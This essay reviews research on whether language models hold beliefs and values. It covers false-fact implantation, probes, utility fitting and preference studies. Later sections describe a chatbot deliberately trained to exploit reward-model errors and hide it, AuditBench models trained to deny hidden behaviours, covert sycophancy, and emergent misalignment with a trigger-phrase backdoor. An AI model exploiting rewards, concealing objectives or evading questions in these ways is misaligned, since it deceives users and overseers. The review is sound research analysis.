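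The adversarial probes are a harder test. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted for comparison. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to label the implanted falsehoods as false and everything else correctly, then tested it on the remaining topic. If any single direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, this method should tend to find it.

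The researchers found a linear difference between the implanted falsehood and ordinary knowledge for most of the facts. They couldn't find one for any of the events after the cutoff or for three of the five events before it.

They warn that a detectable difference "does not necessarily imply disbelief", and their own analysis shows why. They broke one adversarial probe down into interpretable features. Some concerned false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected if the model disbelieved the claims. Others concerned hypothetical scenarios, or whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web pages do, so the probe may have detected how the model learned a claim. The true implants were meant to control for this, and without them the probe caught more of the false implants.

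Finetuning also leaves traces unrelated to truth. The activations of finetuned models are biased toward the implanted topic even on unrelated text, which could happen whether or not the models believe the implanted claim. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used the cake fact among others, reduced this bias by training on fewer documents or mixing in unrelated ones, but doing so also affected how far the models adopted the false claims.

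### A single model for any claim

Finetuning a new model for every claim is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tags before each document. Then they put facts from outside the training set in the tags and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

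Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning, even in the model's reasoning, the tags or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, rising by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in training facts. The same program had written the training and test facts, which probably raised these rates. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after 4,000.

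The trained model resisted challenges less than models finetuned separately on each fact. In one test, a user twice told each model that reliable sources contradicted the false fact. The original model held on to the fact in 0.6 percent of conversations and the trained model in 47 percent, though the fact was in its prompt throughout.

The belief rate counts an answer as a failure if it includes "according to the provided facts," even though the fact is in the prompt and people often cite sources for things they believe. After training, Qwen3.6 27B, a larger model, acted on the facts about 90 percent of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20 percent of the time. Sutradhar and Roger describe most of this behavior as following the tag. They may be right, but a model can also believe a claim and keep track of where it came from.

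### Training on the measure

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior, to stop the model from citing its prompt. A judge read the model's reasoning and answer, then gave a reward of 1 if the model acted on the fact without naming its source, and 0 otherwise. Belief rates rose, and on some tests they matched those from finetuning separately on each fact.

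However, the training rewarded nearly the same behavior that the test measured. Suppose that before this training, a model that believes the fact leaves out the source 90 percent of the time, and a model that is only following the tag leaves it out 10 percent of the time. An answer without a source then favors belief by 9 to 1. If training raises both figures to 95 percent, the ratio falls to 1 to 1, and such an answer is no longer evidence of belief. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. They partly guarded against this by testing on other kinds of question.

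Some failed attempts show how a high belief rate can be misleading. With one setting, the belief rate reached 1.0, but the model's reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing, which left little room to mention a source. An earlier version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The belief rate reached 0.95, but on direct questions, 78 to 93 percent of the responses that seemed to express belief were citing the prompt.

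### Reading words from the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger no longer trusted the behavior alone, so they also looked at activations, using a method called the Jacobian lens. The activations in a model's middle layers affect which words it will output. The lens estimates that effect and lists the words the activations favor, including words the model never outputs. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten were words like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

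They took one reading just after the model had read the fact in its prompt. The original model averaged 0.534 such words per list for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. Models finetuned on a single false fact showed almost no such words for that fact but averaged 0.324 for the facts the other models were finetuned on, so finetuning on one falsehood hadn't eliminated the signal for others.

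Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, in case the original lens had stopped working after training, and got the same result. They also put other false statements in the system prompt, with and without the tags. Without the tags, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained models. With the tags, it was 1.46 for the original model and at most 0.01 for the trained models.

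This is good evidence that the trained model isn't registering the tagged claims as false and concealing it, but weaker evidence that it believes them. The contrast between tagged and untagged statements would also appear if the model had learned to treat anything inside the tags as settled, which is close to what Bratman called acceptance. Similarly, a lawyer giving her closing speech might not be thinking of the alibi as false, even if she doesn't believe it.

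### Belief or likeness to ordinary knowledge

Belief depth compares an implanted claim with the model's ordinary knowledge, so a perfect score could show at most that the two have the same status. If a model believes that Paris is in France, and an implanted claim matches that belief in every respect relevant to belief, the model believes the implanted claim too. But suppose the model's ordinary answers come from predicting what a well-informed writer would say. Training on thousands of documents in which such writers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F would change that prediction. The model would then use 450°F in oven code, defend it in arguments and represent it much as it represents other things that informed writers say.

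A low score doesn't rule out belief either, because people hold some beliefs shallowly. Someone who heard yesterday that cakes bake at 450°F might believe it, yet fail to think of it when estimating a maintenance budget and drop it as soon as a friend objected. Ordinary knowledge is a demanding standard because it is old, well connected and supported by many sources.

The models also did not acquire these claims the way a reasonable person forms beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' method worked just as well when they replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones or removed them. Yet Shapira and colleagues found that models give more weight to credible sources when a claim appears in a prompt. A belief formed despite a notice that the claim was false is hard to reconcile with Lewis's account, because his interpreter looks for reasonable beliefs. It would be less of a problem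 for Schwitzgebel's account, in which only the resulting dispositions matter.

Part of a high score may also come from changes that have little to do with the claim. A belief about ovens should affect beliefs about baking times but not beliefs about rivers. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to check this. In a model with 3 billion parameters, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but unrelated ones moved too. In Llama 3 8B, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed stable, but related ones didn't always change much. Sutradhar and Roger found a broader side effect when they asked models whether invented things, such as the "Zathrian Ocean", were real. The original Qwen model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, while models finetuned on a single false fact gave it 0.343. Finetuning may have made these models more credulous in general, as well as teaching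 them the false fact.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that the main difficulty in this research is measurement, because models have collections of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp, easily checked beliefs. The gravity model supports this view. It applied the inverse-cube law in one kind of task and rejected it in another, so predicting its next answer requires knowing which kind of task is coming. An average of its scores would hide this difference and suggest that the model was unsure about the law.

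## Attributing values from consistent choices

Researchers can check an implanted belief about baking temperatures against the facts, but values are harder to study because there is usually nothing comparable to check them against. Suppose a model always recommends the vegetarian dish when asked to choose between two recipes. No measurement could show that a preference for meatless meals is mistaken, and even philosophers who think some things are objectively worth wanting don't expect every agent to want them.

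A model's choices also depend on its beliefs. It may suggest meatless recipes because it wants to spare animals, or because it wants to please the asker and believes that most people who ask for recipes are trying to eat less meat. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address this by asking a model for its probabilities along with its decision, then working out how bad each kind of error would have to be to best justify that decision. This is Smolin and Wilder's threshold calculation in reverse. For example, a model that starts screening patients at a 10 percent risk is acting as if missing a case were nine times as bad as screening a healthy person. The method assumes that the model acts on the probabilities it states and that its decisions serve its values reasonably well. Experiments on stated confidence cast some doubt on the first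 assumption, and if the second is false, we can infer almost nothing about the model's values from its decisions.

### One policy and three agents

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered a machine that watches people to learn what they want. Because people make systematic mistakes, the machine has to infer two things at once. One is a reward function R, which gives the value to the person of each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases. Together they have to produce the person's policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation:

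p(R) = π

The same problem arises for the model that always recommends the vegetarian dish. At least three different agents would have that policy:

- A rational agent gives the vegetarian dish a reward of 1 and the meat dish 0, and picks the higher. It recommends the vegetarian dish.
- An anti-rational agent has the opposite rewards, −1 for the vegetarian dish and 0 for the meat dish, and picks the lower. It also recommends the vegetarian dish, which is the one it likes less.
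- An agent with a fixed rule gives both dishes a reward of 0. Its planner outputs "vegetarian" whatever the rewards are, so it wants nothing.

If an observer doesn't assume that a model is rational, every possible reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. Watching the model for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer already knows the whole policy. This problem is worse than the earlier one, where two models had different probabilities and values but the products matched. Both of those models chose rationally and wanted to give correct advice.

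A machine that mistakenly concluded the agent was anti-rational and tried to help it would serve it steak. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that the risk of a serious mistake is general. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

It is natural to reply that the rational agent is the simplest of the three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Their argument has four steps:

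1. Anyone who has the planner and the reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each of the three agents above takes only a few lines of code to build from the policy. The agent with a fixed rule, for instance, needs only the policy and a zero.
3. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be.
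4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. So whatever the right explanation is, its opposite is almost equally simple.

They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these, so a preference for simplicity would count against the right answer. A realistic account of a shopper, for example, would have to specify how much an irrelevant number raises the price she will pay, and why it seems to affect her more with chocolate than with wine.

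One objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs. This limit seems fair, since anyone who designed a language to favor one explanation would have to defend the design.

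Another objection is that people infer one another's preferences every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and how sensibly others choose, which they can't have learned from observation alone. The principle of charity is one such assumption. An interpretationist who thinks an agent must be roughly rational to have values at all can rule out the anti-rational agent immediately.

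Charity helps less in ruling out the fixed rule, which is also the more realistic rival explanation for a language model's choices. Developers reward particular kinds of output, and a model could learn to produce them without wanting anything. Evidence from inside the model could help, because a system that compares two dishes works differently from one that always outputs "vegetarian". Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule out using such evidence, because it concerns only what can be inferred from a policy.

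### Fitting utilities to choices

The most influential attempt to find values in models' choices assumes that the models choose roughly rationally and measures how well one ranking explains their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and required an answer of "A" or "B". They tried both orders of the options and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

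They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible with

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts a number to a probability along the bell curve. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should pick the first about 84 percent of the time.

More capable models fit this formula better. They also had fewer cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a car and a car to a parrot. A model that chose at random would have a cycle in 25 percent of groups of three options, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cyclic. The rate was below 1 percent for the largest models. The rankings also predicted some answers to more open-ended questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models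 named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

These results make it very unlikely that the models were picking at random. They don't exclude the agent with a fixed rule, because a rule such as "pick the outcome with fewer deaths" never produces a cycle either.

The most widely discussed finding was that GPT-4o, now an old model, seemed to value lives differently by country. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

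U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives saved, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The exchange rate is sensitive to a, which measures how much the model responds to the number of lives. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about 10. If a were 0.5, the same gap in b would imply a rate of about 100. A model with only a modest preference between countries can therefore produce a very high exchange rate if it hardly distinguishes ten lives from a hundred.

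### What happens when models can decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, where every point favored one side or the other, GPT-4o's answers again produced a ranking. When the scale also had a midpoint for "no preference", GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair.

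This happens across many models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave such answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time.

The neutral answers have two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have no preference, and the forced choice may bring out a weak association that breaks the tie. Or it may have learned that it should say all lives are equal, while its other choices follow a different pattern. Mazeika and colleagues favor the second explanation and note that the model may deny having a preference if someone asks directly.

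Changing the amounts would help show whether a consistent choice reflects a strong preference or only a tie-breaker. A tie-breaker should lose its effect once one side offers clearly more. Mazeika and colleagues found this pattern for some other choices. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They infer that always answering "A" expresses indifference. Their curves suggest that the model's preferences between countries are harder to overturn, which is some evidence against a mere tie-breaker. Khan and colleagues didn't estimate exchange rates, so their result doesn't directly contradict this. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a stricter test, which turns Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into ladders of seven amounts to check whether a model reliably prefers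 more of an outcome it favors.

The two studies' results also seem to conflict on how much the presentation of a question affects a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabeled the options or put the question after pages of computer code. Khan and colleagues gave five models an international opinion survey and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

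In another experiment, the models rated cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models for reasons before rating shifted their average preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1. It had almost no effect on the ratings of letters that differed in attitude to hierarchy.

These findings are compatible, because a model's ranking can stay the same when the wording changes even if the strength of each preference, or the model's willingness to express one, changes. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options before fitting utilities, which removes some of the effects that Khan and colleagues measured. The forced choices are decent evidence of how a model will answer other forced choices, but predicting what it will do in a hiring decision requires testing it on hiring decisions, in more than one format.

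### Stated preferences and choices with consequences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their decisions in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) makes a similar comparison in six models and reports substantial gaps that varied with culture and topic.

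But a decision in a scenario is still an answer about an imaginary case. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, raise this objection to *Alignment Revisited*, in which a model might be asked whether it would divert a runaway trolley. In their own study, 20 models had to carry out whatever they chose. One experiment offered a choice between a task and a version twice as long, such as alphabetizing 20 words or 40. When output length was the same, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The gap was larger in more capable models.

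In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features held equal, the estimated effect was −310 points on the Elo scale that chess players use. That corresponds to choosing such a question about

1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing the asker without telling them anything false. The name assumes a motive, though. A model might avoid these questions because it expects to answer them badly.

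More capable models again had fewer cycles among their choices of questions. For choices among professional tasks, the trend may be partly an artifact. When the researchers excluded models that strongly favored whichever option came first or second, the correlation weakened to −0.25 and was not statistically significant. They reasonably count picking by position as incoherent, but then some of the improvement has little to do with values.

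When a model has to do the task it picks, its choice has a consequence, but that doesn't show that the model cares which task it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models care about what they choose by offering them outcomes they seemed to want. They first fitted utilities for seven models, as Mazeika and colleagues had, and these predicted 94 percent of new choices on average. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the prize compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written for low-ranked ones.

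| What changed in the prompt | Entry compared | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | The one written for the preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | The one written with the appeal | 76.8% |
| A harmful cause as the prize | The one written for the harmful cause | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when told to, so they weren't doing their best otherwise. Yet the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve their essays. Someone who wanted to save those lives, and believed a better essay would do it, would presumably try harder.

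The models may not have believed in the sponsor. The harmful prizes did make the writing worse, so the models took some account of the prize, but a trained aversion to harmful content could produce that effect without any belief that the harm would occur. A preference can also guide choices without affecting effort. A professional translator may favor one charity over another and translate just as well for both. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, preferences predicted the models' advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

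So the rankings predict some behavior outside the original questions, though less than the word "value" suggests. They predict choices fairly well and effort poorly, if at all.

### A model with a hidden objective

A model can make ordinary choices in almost every conversation and still have an unusual objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately gave a chatbot such an objective. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Reward models make systematic errors, and the researchers trained the chatbot to exploit these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

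Researchers trained a chatbot in two stages. It first learned from documents about many errors that reward models make, including a supposed tendency to overrate recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors. Afterward, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and it also exploited errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. An objective of pleasing reward models would explain this, but a separate habit for each rewarded error wouldn't.

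Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three identified the objective, using between them prompts designed to make the chatbot reveal it, searches of the training data, and a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features. The fourth team could only converse with the chatbot and did not identify the objective. This is a small sample, and the teams differed in skill as well as access. But they all knew that something might be wrong, and someone who only wanted a recipe would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

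Anthropic's *AuditBench* includes 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. All of them were trained not to admit the behavior when asked directly, so their stated preferences are useless as evidence about it. Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested.

### Broad changes from narrow training

In the second case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They unintentionally produced a model that also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions it did so about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. This is emergent misalignment, the effect that Sturgeon and colleagues compared with role-play.

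At that rate, ten independent answers would all be harmless about 11 percent of the time. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Without the phrase, its answers to the other questions seemed ordinary too, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have asked thousands of questions without detecting the problem.

One explanation is that training on insecure code made a malicious persona more likely. The model has read a lot of text by and about people who would secretly sabotage someone's code, and such people tend to be unpleasant in other ways. This explanation is supported by the fact that the same code didn't make the model malicious when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class. Researchers at OpenAI later found that a feature in a model's activations associated with morally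 dubious characters strongly influenced how misaligned its answers were.

The effects of narrow training also depend on the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before the training could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. The training also changed the activations in overlapping ways for the training prompts and the unrelated questions. This is consistent with one general shift in the model, possibly a change of persona, but the overlap doesn't show what the shift represents.

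### A value, a habit or a persona's trait

A model that always recommends vegetarian dishes could do so because of a value, a trained habit or a persona with that trait. If it has a value, its choices should depend on what it believes about the food. It should stop recommending a vegetable soup if it learns from a reliable source that the soup contains beef stock. It should also favor meals without meat when nobody has raised the subject, such as when planning the catering for a conference, and accept some extra cost to get them. A habit of preferring recipes labeled "vegetarian" would probably persist after the model learned about the beef stock, and might not affect the catering plan at all.

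Changing the model's role, as in the earlier tests for role-play, is a better way to detect a persona's trait. If the preference disappears when the model plays a steakhouse chef and returns whenever it is the usual assistant, the preference seems to belong to the assistant persona. But a model that held the preference itself might also not express it while playing the chef, so the test works best if researchers can also examine the model's internals.

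In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations. They then edited Gemma's activations along the probe's direction, raising one task and lowering the other. This moved the chance that Gemma would choose a given task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. A model that followed a fixed rule about wording would be unlikely to have such a direction, so this is good evidence that Gemma compares tasks by something like an evaluation.

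Gilg and colleagues also prompted the models to adopt other personas, including an evil one whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the usual assistant. The probe's predictions for the evil persona had a correlation of 0.24 with that persona's choices, whereas the correlation should have been negative if the probe had recorded only what the usual assistant likes. In Gemma, the probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, and the order reversed under the evil persona. The personas apparently share some of the mechanism for evaluating options and use it to favor different things. The researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas.

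It is less certain what the direction represents. The same probe also gave different scores to true and false statements, so it may track something broader than preference, such as whether a response suits the context. Gilg and colleagues argue that the direction does not track obedience to the persona prompt, partly because editing the direction can make a model choose a task the persona would reject. But what the direction does when researchers edit it may differ from what it normally represents.

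If Gilg and colleagues are right, a persona's trait can also be a value. While the persona is active, the preference may respond to beliefs, extend to new situations and influence choices through an inner evaluation. How long the value lasts, and in which conversations, still depends on whether the believer is the persona, the instance or the weights.

The findings about particular preferences support different readings. GPT-4o's ranking of countries is weak evidence of a value, because the model abandons the ranking when it can answer neutrally, and similar rankings in other models don't make them try harder. Emergent misalignment looks more like a persona's trait, since it depended so much on the purpose of the insecure code. The dislike of tedious tasks is harder to classify. It appeared in many models and in choices they had to carry out, but a habit of keeping repetitive output short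 would explain much of it. Researchers could offer such a model a tedious task whose longer version clearly helps someone, then repeat the offer under several personas. The evidence for a model having an objective of its own is strongest for the chatbot that exploited unrewarded errors in reward models, even though its ordinary answers gave the least sign of one.
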